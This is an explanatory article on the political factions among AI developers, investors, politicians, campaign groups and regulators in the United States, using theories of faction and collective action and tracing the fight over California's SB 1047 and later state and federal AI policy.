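# Political factions among AI developers, their allies and their regulators

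## The companies, politicians, campaign groups and regulators involved

Since about 2023, the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), their suppliers and investors, politicians, campaign groups and government agencies have formed rival blocs over how to govern the technology. Members of a bloc act together on an issue whether or not they share motives. Most of the struggle takes place in the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, though British and European officials are also involved. The blocs do not match the two American parties or the industry's commercial rivalries. Elon Musk and Sam Altman have fought each other in court for more than two years, yet both backed a call in September 2026 to pace the development of new models, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

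### The developers and their quarrel

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, the software behind products such as ChatGPT. Five American companies matter most here: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. They want much the same things commercially, including chips, electricity, customers and the freedom to release products, but their politics differ. OpenAI, Google and Meta have each pressed for one set of national rules in place of varying state laws. Anthropic has supported some state laws and tighter limits on chip exports. Musk has warned for more than a decade that AI could destroy humanity.

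Former leaders of OpenAI founded both Anthropic and xAI. Musk, Altman and nine others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory, and Musk put in $38 million during its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He left in 2018, by OpenAI's account because the other founders would not give him control. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft. Dario Amodei, who led its research, left at the end of 2020 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, and they founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei says the group had its own idea of how to build AI systems safely and thought it more useful to pursue it elsewhere than to keep arguing. He rejects the explanation, often given by outsiders, that they left because of the Microsoft deal. Musk started xAI in 2023, after ChatGPT had made OpenAI famous.

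Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, in 2024. He claims he gave money on the condition that OpenAI would be open source and stay a nonprofit. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called the evidence unclear but let the claim go to trial. She had earlier refused to block OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company, citing evidence that Musk had himself considered making the same change, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. OpenAI countersued. In a filing quoted by The Hill, its lawyers wrote that Musk had "made it his project to take down OpenAI".

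No court has decided whether OpenAI betrayed its founding purpose. At the trial, a nine-person advisory jury took about two hours to find, on 18 May 2026, that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language legal commentary, explains that jurors who reached that answer had no further questions to consider. Musk called the result a calendar technicality and announced an appeal, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). He could not file the appeal immediately because other claims in the case remain open. He asked the judge for a separate final judgment on the claims already decided, but she had not granted it when Mondaq's commentary appeared months later.

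In those open claims, Musk and xAI allege that OpenAI and Microsoft shut out rivals by discouraging OpenAI's investors from backing competitors and by giving each other exclusive terms on technology and computing power. Gonzalez Rogers has voiced doubts, citing "fierce competition" in the industry, and in July she appointed a mediator for the whole dispute. *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (Swift and Wilts, 2026) describes Musk as apparently the only private litigant to have brought a broad challenge to the big AI alliances.

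Musk's other lawsuits have had mixed results. In June a San Francisco judge dismissed xAI's claim that OpenAI had induced an engineer to steal xAI's trade secrets, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). In Texas, Musk's companies accuse OpenAI of colluding with Apple, partly by building ChatGPT into the iPhone and excluding his chatbot, Grok. Apple settled in September on secret terms. OpenAI denies that the arrangement is exclusive and has asked the court to rule without a trial. If the judge refuses, a jury in Fort Worth will hear the case from 15 March 2027, according to Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026).

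### Chip makers and venture investors

Nvidia designs most of the processors that developers use to train their models. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants more data centres in the United States and permission to sell advanced chips in China. He argues that a ban only leaves the Chinese market to Chinese competitors.

Venture investors fund many young companies, so they tend to judge a rule by what it would cost a start-up. Andreessen Horowitz, a Californian firm, is the most politically active of them. Its best argument is that compliance takes a far larger share of a small company's budget than of Google's, so heavy rules could protect the large companies that lawmakers mean to restrain.

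Investors have also held office. Donald Trump began his second term with two venture capitalists, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, as his AI czar and senior AI adviser. Both stepped down in 2026, though Sacks still sits on Trump's technology council, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Scott Kupor, a former managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz, runs the federal personnel office and helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump formed in October to coordinate federal AI policy. Critics of such appointments speak of regulatory capture, in which regulation is steered to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. A career in the industry does not prove capture, since governments also recruit there for expertise. But Sacks and Krishnan were experts in investing, as the Associated Press notes, and not in testing models.

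### The wings of the two parties

On the Republican side, the tech right consists of investors, founders and officials who favour light regulation and fast development. They argue that fifty sets of state rules would slow American companies while China catches up. Some also make religious arguments. Biometric Update's *AI regulation set to become US midterm battleground*, a commentary hostile to this camp, dwells on the investor Peter Thiel's claim that strict AI regulation would help usher in the Antichrist. It concedes, however, that the China argument is the one likely to sway congressional committees.

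The populist right, which includes Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, distrusts large technology companies and wants to restrain them, especially to protect children and jobs. Hawley's GUARD Act, a bill with Democratic co-sponsors to protect minors from AI chatbots, cleared the Senate Judiciary Committee in May 2026, according to the National Law Review. The two Republican wings disagree over preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Trump and the tech right want Congress to preempt state AI laws, while many populists would rather states keep their power to act.

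Democrats mostly accept federal rules as a minimum but oppose using them to stop states from passing stricter ones. Moderates in the party may settle for a compromise that companies can accept, while progressives want tougher enforcement and a right for individuals to sue. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, has gone much further by proposing a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at every mental task. The penalties would be comparable to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*.

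Democrats won majorities in Congress in November 2026, and WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), a law firm briefing for corporate clients, predicts that broad federal preemption of state AI laws will now fail. Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate committee that handles most AI bills, opposes it. The new members include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53. That law requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework, which sets out capability thresholds and the safeguards tied to them. A threshold might be the point at which a model could give real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon.

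The industry spent money on these elections mainly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Developers and investors funded rival super PACs.

### Campaign groups

The groups that want more regulation have different reasons for wanting it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) lobbies in Washington for safeguards that both parties could accept. The Future of Life Institute fears that people will lose control of advanced AI and has campaigned against the race to build superintelligence. Civil-rights organisations such as Upturn and the Brennan Center for Justice care more about what AI systems already do to people, for instance in policing, lending or public benefits.

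These concerns can conflict. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that by treating model safety as a national security matter, the administration invites secrecy and sidelines consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Someone who mainly fears an AI-designed pathogen might welcome the involvement of intelligence officials that worries Toh. Trade associations on the other side, such as TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, lobby for the companies and generally oppose state AI bills.

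### The official bodies

The Biden administration set up the American testing body in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He wanted companies to have a place to get a model checked, but said "we're not going to regulate it", as quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. MacKenzie wrote for ARI in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the core mission would continue under the new name.

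The centre's third name came from Trump's dislike of the word "artificial". In late September 2026 he ordered the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". By 12 October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Musk said he would rename his AI business to match, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. Under the order, the new term covers the technologies that federal law already defines as AI, at least until officials propose another definition. It does not refer to the hypothetical superintelligence that Sanders wants to ban.

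The second renaming barely changed the centre's mandate. NIST (2025) described CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and research on commercial AI systems, and NIST's current page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeats the description with "SI" in place of "AI". The staff make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for what NIST calls demonstrable risks: cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. They also assess Chinese models and have the job of guarding American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

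CAISSI's funding, leadership and independence have mattered more than its name. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent director, the Associated Press (AP) reported in November. It has also stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the staff now report informally to a White House office. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials would answer to Trump's science and cyber advisers. Critics fear the White House could soften findings to please the industry. Others think a small office far from the president gets ignored, and that closer ties might bring it money.

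Britain's AI Security Institute was founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025. It tests frontier models, often before release, but cannot stop a company from releasing one. The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has stronger powers. It supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, and the Commission can demand documents from developers and fine them.

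### The questions that divide them

People's views on how dangerous AI is do not determine their views on who should regulate it. Anthropic listed "existential risk to humanity" among the risk factors in the prospectus for its share offering, according to Tom's Hardware, while Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a hoax. Yet Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) reports that Trump, Musk, Huang, Anthropic's Amodei, Brockman and the heads of Google and Meta all signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The signatories promised internal monitoring, outside assessments and independent board committees, all of it voluntary. For Trump the accord was self-policing in place of law, but someone who expects catastrophe can sign the same text as a first step.

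The factions also disagree about whether developers should release their models openly. A developer of an open-weight model publishes its numerical parameters, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Closed models stay on the company's servers. Meta, Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz have championed open models as a check on the power of a few companies. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their strongest models closed, and defenders of that choice point out that nobody can recall a published model or stop users from removing its safeguards. Chinese companies release many of the best open models, so the debate also involves national security. The law firm WilmerHale expects Congress to scrutinize American firms that host these Chinese models.

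Some developers want limits on what the armed forces may do with their models and some officials reject such limits, which is the central issue in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Nvidia disagrees with Anthropic and with China hawks in both parties over sales of advanced chips to China. Jobs and data centres draw in voters who have no opinion on the other issues. Candidates from both parties campaigned in 2026 on job losses and rising electricity bills, and in a poll that Tom's Hardware cites, 73% of Americans said they would resist a data centre in their neighbourhood.

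| Question | On one side | On the other |
|---|---|---|
| Should developers pace frontier work? | Anthropic, Altman, Musk | Trump |
| Should federal law override state AI laws? | Trump, the tech right, Andreessen Horowitz | Most Democrats, many populist Republicans, Anthropic |
| Should Nvidia sell advanced chips to China? | Nvidia, Trump's Commerce Department | Anthropic, many Democrats, Republican China hawks |
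| Should data centres go up quickly? | Trump, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI | Sanders, local opponents from both parties |

Anthropic is on the same side as Musk in the first row, populist Republicans in the second, China hawks in the third, and Trump and Nvidia in the last. The entries are simplified, and the Trump administration's view in particular has changed over time. In May 2026, after previews of Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials about cyberattacks, the White House considered requiring developers to get government clearance before releasing some frontier models. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's review of new medicines, the National Law Review reported. Four months later, Trump signed the voluntary accord instead.

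## How political theory explains factions and parties

Companies and politicians who agree about one AI question often disagree about the next. James Madison argued in *The Federalist 10* (1787), an essay defending the proposed American Constitution, that overlapping disagreements like these make a large country safer to govern. Later writers asked what holds a faction together, why some groups organise and others never do, and how a nonpartisan issue becomes partisan.

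### Why factions form and how to contain them

Madison defined a faction as a group of citizens, whether a majority or a minority, who share a passion or interest that conflicts with other people's rights or with the lasting good of the community. A trade association that lobbies for its members is a faction in this sense only if its aims would harm others. Two sides in a dispute over AI can each call the other a faction because they disagree about who would suffer.

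Madison considered two ways a government could try to remove the causes of faction, and rejected both. It could abolish liberty, since people who may not speak or organise cannot form factions, but he thought this would be worse than faction itself. Or it could give all citizens the same opinions and interests, which he considered impossible because people reason fallibly and their self-love influences their opinions. They also differ in their talent for acquiring property, so they end up with different kinds and amounts of it. Madison considered these differences the most common and durable source of faction, since creditors want different laws from debtors, and landowners from manufacturers.

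James Madison did not expect legislators to settle conflicts between factions impartially. Nobody may judge his own case in court, yet legislators who vote on debts or taxes often belong to a group that will gain or lose from the result. Madison accepted that a wise leader might balance the interests, but he warned that "enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm".

Madison concluded that a government can control the effects of faction but not remove its causes. A minority faction can obstruct the government and disturb the country, but the majority can outvote it. A majority faction is more dangerous because it can oppress everyone else by lawful means. To prevent that, either the majority must not share the same passion at the same time, or its members must be unable to act on it together. A small direct democracy offers no protection, since everyone meets in one place and a common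 passion spreads easily. In a republic, elected representatives may take a wider view than their voters, though Madison admitted that schemers could win elections and then betray the public.

Madison relied more on the size of the republic. He reversed the traditional view, held by opponents of the Constitution, that a free republic had to be small. A large republic contains more interests, so a majority is less likely to share a motive for oppressing others. If it does, its members find it harder to discover their own strength and act together. He thought a "rage for paper money" might take hold in one state but would be less likely to spread through the whole Union.

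If this reasoning holds for AI, no bloc will control Congress for long, because every national majority has to include people who disagree about something else. A faction will also succeed in a single state before it succeeds in Washington. Supporters of preemption who see state AI laws as products of local passions can use that second point. Their opponents can reply that, under preemption, a national faction would govern every state at once if one formed.

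Two of Madison's assumptions look weaker today. Distance no longer keeps people with the same grievance apart, and national parties exist to build the majorities he hoped would rarely form. He discussed dividing power within the government separately, in *Federalist No. 51*.

In *Of Parties in General*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume separated personal factions, which rest on friendship or hatred among the people involved, from real ones, which rest on a difference of opinion or interest. He then divided real factions by motive. Some people join from interest, which he called the most reasonable and excusable motive. Others join from principle, and others from affection for a person or family they want as rulers, often without having met them.

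Hume could understand factions of principle when the principles lead to conflicting actions. For example, two people who believe that different families have the right to rule cannot both get their way. He could not see why people should fight over beliefs that demand nothing of anyone else, as he thought they did in religious disputes. People who believe advanced AI could destroy humanity usually want laws that would also bind people who do not, so their conflict is a practical one, though the argument may sound as speculative as a religious dispute.

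Most factions mix these motives. Musk's quarrel with Altman is personal, but it also concerns a charity's purpose and the rivalry of two companies. Hume thought that a religious conflict could be a matter of principle for the people and of interest for the priests who led them. He also thought that interest usually moved the leaders of the British parties of his time more than it moved their followers. If that holds for AI, an executive who warns about catastrophe will accept a compromise sooner than the activists who share the warning. Affection leads to another prediction, that people who support Trump out of personal loyalty would have followed him in 2026 when he went from considering government clearance of new models to signing a voluntary accord.

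Hume also observed that a party can outlive the disagreement that created it. In medieval Italy, the Guelfs supported the pope and the Ghibellines the emperor, and they kept their names and hatreds long after that difference had disappeared. Similarly, a voter could come to oppose an AI rule only because the other party proposed it.

### Who organises, and with whom

Madison expected the majority to outvote a selfish minority. The economist Mancur Olson's 1965 theory, summarised in his dictionary entry *collective action* (2008), explains why the majority often fails to organise at all. When a group wins a benefit that every member enjoys, each member receives it whether or not he helped. In a large group, his own contribution will almost never decide the result. A rational, self-interested member therefore leaves the work to others, and if everyone reasons this way, nobody does it.

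Some invented figures show how strong the effect can be. Suppose a safety rule would cost each of five developers $100 million a year and be worth $10 a year to each of 100 million citizens. The citizens would gain $1 billion, twice what the developers would lose. Suppose also that a $20 million lobbying campaign raises the paying side's chance of winning by 30 percentage points. One developer could fund the campaign alone and expect to profit, since a 30-point better chance of avoiding a $100 million cost is worth $30 million. If every dollar counted equally, a citizen who gave $5 to a campaign for the rule would increase her own expected benefit by less than a ten-thousandth of a cent.

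Olson argued that groups can overcome this problem if they are small or have selective incentives. A member who wins something for a group of ten identical members keeps a tenth of the gain, rather than the millionth they would keep in a group of a million. Members of a small group also notice when someone fails to contribute, so they have a reason to bargain. Larger groups need selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributes. Some unions have made membership a condition of employment, and professional associations offer their members journals and insurance. Established groups find such incentives more easily than poor or unorganised ones, so Olson expected collective action generally to favour people who are already well placed.

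Olson's theory of collective action predicts that a handful of AI developers and investors will organise more effectively than the public. It also predicts that the richest of them will pay for lobbying that benefits smaller companies for free, which Olson called "exploitation of the great by the small". Campaigns for AI safety can also overcome free-riding if a few donors care enough to fund them alone. But the theory starts from groups whose members want the same thing, whereas the leading American developers disagree about state laws and each is rich enough to campaign against the others.

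Companies also need arguments that appeal to people who will not share the profits. Bruce Yandle described one way of getting them in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), when he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices competition and consumer protection. The title refers to laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they thought drinking on the Sabbath was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold illegal liquor, supported them because the ban removed their lawful competitors for a day. Lee explains in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* that the bootleggers' financial interest might not have won the ban without the Baptists' moral case.

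Yandle wrote that industry and labour want regulators to protect them "from competition, from technological change, and from losses" (reprinted on the economics blog Cafe Hayek, 2025). Allies who support the same regulation on moral grounds may be sincere. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, treats Yandle's model as an extension of George Stigler's theory of regulatory capture and adds that such alliances need not be cynical.

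Opponents of AI regulation adopted the "bootleggers and Baptists" idea early. In this account, the Baptists are people who fear AI, and the bootleggers are the large developers that heavy rules would protect from start-ups. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, used the idea in 2023 on a podcast that his firm sponsored, Fortune (2023) reported. Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism* raised the same problem after Altman asked the Senate in May 2023 to regulate powerful AI systems.

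The model applies equally well to the people who cite it. An investor who profits from light regulation also benefits from allies with a public-spirited argument, such as the need to stay ahead of China. Yandle's theory predicts that AI laws will pass when they suit some companies and someone else can defend them on moral grounds. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a working paper based partly on its author's experience in several administrations, found that the successful moral argument can vary dramatically from one administration to another. A company might therefore defend the same rule as a safety measure under one president and as a defence against China under the next. The theory doesn't settle whether the moral argument is correct, and a rule that enriches OpenAI could still prevent a disaster.

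Olson and Yandle explain alliances mainly by what members gain, while the political scientist Paul Sabatier gave more weight to what they believe. In his advocacy coalition framework, introduced in 1987, officials, lobbyists, researchers and journalists form a coalition when they share beliefs about a policy and coordinate over many years. Their deepest beliefs, such as how far to trust markets, hardly ever change. Their beliefs about the policy field hold the coalition together and change slowly. In AI, one such belief might be that developers should need government permission to release dangerous models. Members compromise more readily on details such as reporting deadlines.

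Under Sabatier's theory, AI coalitions should survive lost bills and elections, and a company that joins for profit without sharing a coalition's beliefs should be an unreliable ally. However, the stable coalitions he describes are found on established issues. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) points out that on new issues some people have not yet decided what they want, and unexpected alliances are possible.

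### How a new issue acquires party sides

AI was still a new subject for American state legislatures between 2019 and 2022, and many AI bills won votes from both parties. Jacobson and colleagues looked for the conditions that preserved or ended this cooperation. They surveyed legislators and conducted four case studies, using votes, hearings and testimony. They found six state laws regulating AI that were enacted in those years, and the case studies cover five of them.

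In one account, four "partisan triggers" may divide legislators over a bill. The first is the definition of the problem, for instance when a sponsor presents an algorithm as a source of racial injustice rather than as a machine that nobody can inspect. The second is the policy tool, since a duty to inform people requires less of government than a ban. The third is the choice of witnesses, because a professor may persuade both parties where a civil-rights group or a business lobby persuades only one. The fourth is the policy subsystem that handles the bill, meaning the officials, interest groups and experts who regularly deal with a subject such as insurance or policing, together with their usual arguments and remedies.

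AI touches so many subjects that sponsors can often choose among subsystems. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping", which means pursuing a goal in whichever subsystem offers the best political prospects. It differs from venue shopping, in which campaigners choose between institutions, such as a court and a legislature.

Idaho's 2019 law concerned algorithms that assess the risk of releasing defendants before trial. Supporters first argued that the tools could be racially biased, which opponents dismissed as speculation. The Republican sponsor then argued for transparency, complaining that nobody could tell how much weight the software gave each factor. The legislature removed a requirement to show that the tools were free of bias, then unanimously passed a bill that opened the documents behind the tools to public inspection, with no exception for trade secrets.

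The American Bail Coalition, a trade group for bail insurers, was central to drafting and amending the bill. Its members had a commercial reason to restrain the software, because they lose business when courts release defendants without bail. The American Civil Liberties Union also testified, describing a lawsuit over algorithms in Idaho's Medicaid decisions, and this example won over some legislators who had opposed the bill. The combination closely resembles Yandle's, and it formed in a Republican-dominated legislature.

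In Illinois, opposition to rules on AI in hiring depended on the policy tool. Both parties supported a 2019 law requiring employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews. Two years later, legislators proposed an amendment requiring employers who relied solely on AI to choose candidates for in-person interviews to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires. The amendment had no enforcement provisions, but a small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against it.

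In 2021, Colorado passed a law on a party-line vote to address discrimination by AI systems that set insurance prices. It required companies to test their own systems and report the results. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed it or asked for drastic changes. Twelve civil-rights, consumer and economic-justice organisations supported it, and no academics testified.

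A year later, some of the Republicans who had fought the insurance law voted for a tougher law on facial recognition, which paused purchases by police and public schools. Six academics gave evidence in favour, and only the Security Industry Association and a representative of the developer Clearview AI opposed it. Jacobson and colleagues also credit the inclusion of schools, which took the debate beyond the usual party arguments about policing.

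A survey emailed to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 received responses from 129 offices in 44 states. Of the respondents, 96% wanted AI to be managed carefully and 65% thought it better to start regulating immediately than to wait. The parties differed much more on some questions than on others.

| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
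| Would support data privacy legislation | 70% | 61% |
| Government should formally regulate AI | 67% | 38% |
| Risks of police use outweigh the benefits | 51% | 18% |
| Risks of autonomous weapons outweigh the benefits | 65% | 29% |
| Risks of automating labour outweigh the benefits | 30% | 18% |
| Risks of self-driving cars outweigh the benefits | 28% | 31% |

Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely to support more government capacity and expertise in AI. They ranked private companies much higher as advisers than Democrats did. On ethical and social questions, both parties on average ranked academics second among seven kinds of adviser, which fits the evidence from Colorado's facial recognition hearings.

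The survey's response rate of about 2% is a serious weakness. Offices that answered an email about AI were probably more interested in AI than those that did not, and staff could reply on a legislator's behalf. Nobody from California or Texas took part. Republicans made up 65% of the sample but 54% of all state legislators. With roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, the gap between the parties on an evenly divided question must be about 18 points to pass the usual test of statistical significance. The differences over police and weapons are large enough to take seriously. The small differences over ethics and privacy do not show that the parties agreed, because a survey this small could easily miss a real disagreement.

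The case studies have a different limitation, since they cover only bills that passed. If neither party can pass a bill alone, one that provokes a party fight will probably fail and be left out of the study. Colorado's insurance law passed despite such a fight because Democrats had a majority. Jacobson and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot observe bills that failed because of partisanship, though they expect the same triggers to apply to them. Four cases also cannot show the effect of each trigger separately. Colorado's two laws differed in their subject, remedy and witnesses, so nobody can tell how many Republican votes the professors won.

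Jacobson and colleagues suspect that even the agreements were a "pseudo-consensus", in which Democrats accepted weak rules as a first step and Republicans accepted them to prevent stronger ones or to make the use of AI respectable. They expect party divisions to widen as developers coordinate their lobbying more and legislators propose stricter rules. Olson likewise thought that groups need time to organise. But the survey and the cases end in 2022, so they support this forecast only indirectly.

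### What officials and the public want

Republican and Democratic local officials moved closer together on AI regulation between 2022 and 2023. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. The share who thought government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, so the gap between the parties fell from 32 points to 16. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, which may explain the change, though Hatz and colleagues cannot rule out other causes.

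The results from Hatz and colleagues also suggest that the parties disagreed more about AI policy than about AI's risks. Republicans and Democrats had similar expectations of most risks and benefits, but Democrats were more supportive of a broad range of policies, including safety regulation, stronger antitrust rules and larger social safety nets. The state legislators showed much the same pattern on general questions, with similar concern about ethics and a large gap over formal regulation, but on policing and weapons the parties disagreed about the risks themselves. A Republican official who told Hatz and colleagues in 2023 that government should regulate AI might still have opposed most of the bills that Democrats proposed.

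Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a more detailed survey of the public, conducted in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents chose between pairs of imaginary regulatory schemes that differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether government or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. The researchers varied these features independently so that they could estimate how much each one affected the choice.

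A scheme that put safety first was 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than one that favoured innovation, about four times the effect of either of the other two features. Americans preferred safety to innovation and government authority to company self-regulation, but had no clear preference between national and international rules. Across the seven countries, people who saw AI as risky were more likely to want regulation. People's position on the left–right scale made no significant difference to whether they wanted regulation or which kind they preferred.

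Lundgren and Tallberg, however, measured ideology rather than party membership. They also estimated its effect across all seven countries together, so the average could hide a division between American Democrats and Republicans. Even if American voters have not yet divided over AI, they may do so after their leaders do. Hatz and colleagues cite research suggesting that, on polarised issues, people tend to adopt the views of their own party's politicians and pay less attention to arguments about the issue.

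## California and New York: the state bills that divided the developers

In 2024 the leading AI developers had to say whether they would accept a binding safety law, California's SB 1047, and they disagreed. Scott Wiener, then a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September 2024 and signed a milder bill by Wiener, SB 53, exactly a year later. New York passed a similar law soon afterwards.

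### What SB 1047 required

The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and over $100 million worth of computing power to train. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), which examined the bill in June, described such models as "not yet known to exist". A smaller company could come under the bill only by retraining one of these models on a very large scale.

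Before training began, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety and security protocol similar to the safety frameworks several companies had adopted voluntarily. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm" and add safeguards. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model.

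The bill also required outside audits, protected whistleblowers and gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Companies that rented out computing power had to check the identity of any customer buying enough to train a covered model. In the June version, the state attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of a model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones.

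In *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, a release from his office, Senator Scott Wiener called the bill a light-touch measure that turned the largest companies' existing promises into law. Developers of open models, which anyone can alter, had reason to disagree. The June text required developers to have reasonable safeguards against critical harm from derivatives of their models as well as from the originals, and it counted an altered copy as a "derivative" unless someone had retrained it with at least 3×10^25 operations. Meta, for example, could not supervise what strangers did with its Llama models. The committee replied that the shutdown duty applied only to models that developers themselves controlled. This addressed the fear of a compulsory kill switch, but developers still had to safeguard against harm from derivatives.

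### Supporters and opponents

| | For SB 1047 | Against SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Elon Musk of xAI; Anthropic, hesitantly, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta |
| Democrats | Wiener, most Democrats in the legislature | Nancy Pelosi, eight other California members of Congress, San Francisco mayor London Breed |
| Researchers | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio | Fei-Fei Li, Andrew Ng, Yann LeCun |
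| Other groups | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action, unions | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, the US Chamber of Commerce, Chamber of Progress, TechNet |

The state Senate first approved the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024, and approved an amended version by 29 to 9 in August. Companies and investors campaigned against it between the two votes. Local News Matters (2024) reported that Google told lawmakers the bill would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. The start-up investor Y Combinator and more than 130 founders warned that the bill's "vague language" could "kill California tech".

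Wiener's office called the final vote bipartisan, although KQED reported that the bill had cleared an Assembly committee along party lines. Much of the fiercest criticism came from other Democrats. Eight California Democrats in Congress asked Newsom for a veto, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). Three of them, Ro Khanna, Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, represented parts of Silicon Valley. Pelosi, who represents San Francisco, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", and Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024) reported that Breed also opposed it. The partisan triggers that Jacobson and colleagues identified in earlier AI bills explain little of this opposition. Local economic interest explains more, though it does not show that the objections were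 insincere.

Researchers disagreed about whether the law should regulate models at all. Fortune (2024) listed Li, a Stanford professor, Ng, who founded Google Brain, and LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, among the bill's opponents. Hinton and Bengio, whose work underlies modern AI, supported it. Some employees at leading AI companies also supported it in a signed statement, arguing that developers could feasibly test their strongest models for severe harms. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) names xAI's head of legal among the signatories, along with Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence. Fortune (2024) reported that Musk found it "a tough call" but thought California should probably pass the bill.

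OpenAI argued that SB 1047 would slow innovation and that Congress should regulate AI safety instead. Wiener agreed that federal law would be better and said he probably wouldn't have proposed the bill if Congress had acted, according to LAist. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also preferred federal law but doubted that Congress would act in time. Their main disagreement was over what a state should do in the meantime.

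### The changes Anthropic asked for

In a letter to the Assembly dated 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) refused to support the bill as it stood but promised support if legislators made all of its proposed changes. It objected mainly to enforcement before any harm had occurred, arguing that nobody yet knew which safety practices worked, so officials might require the wrong ones. Anthropic's leaders had spent months refining the company's own safety framework, but applying it to a product for the first time still exposed many ambiguities.

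Anthropic proposed that each developer design and publish its own protocol. The state would step in before a catastrophe only if a company failed to publish or follow its protocol, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe happened and a poor protocol had contributed to it, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic contrasted AI developers with the maker of a laptop that a terrorist uses to plan an attack. The laptop maker cannot prevent this use, but a developer can train its model to refuse to help.

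The proposal would let companies adapt their methods as they learned. However, the threat of damages deters a company less when a catastrophe could cost more than the company is worth, and courts award damages only after someone has been harmed.

The company also wanted to drop the Frontier Model Division, a planned state agency, along with the identity checks on cloud customers and the criminal penalties for perjury. It asked for narrower whistleblower protection and 15 days to report incidents instead of 72 hours.

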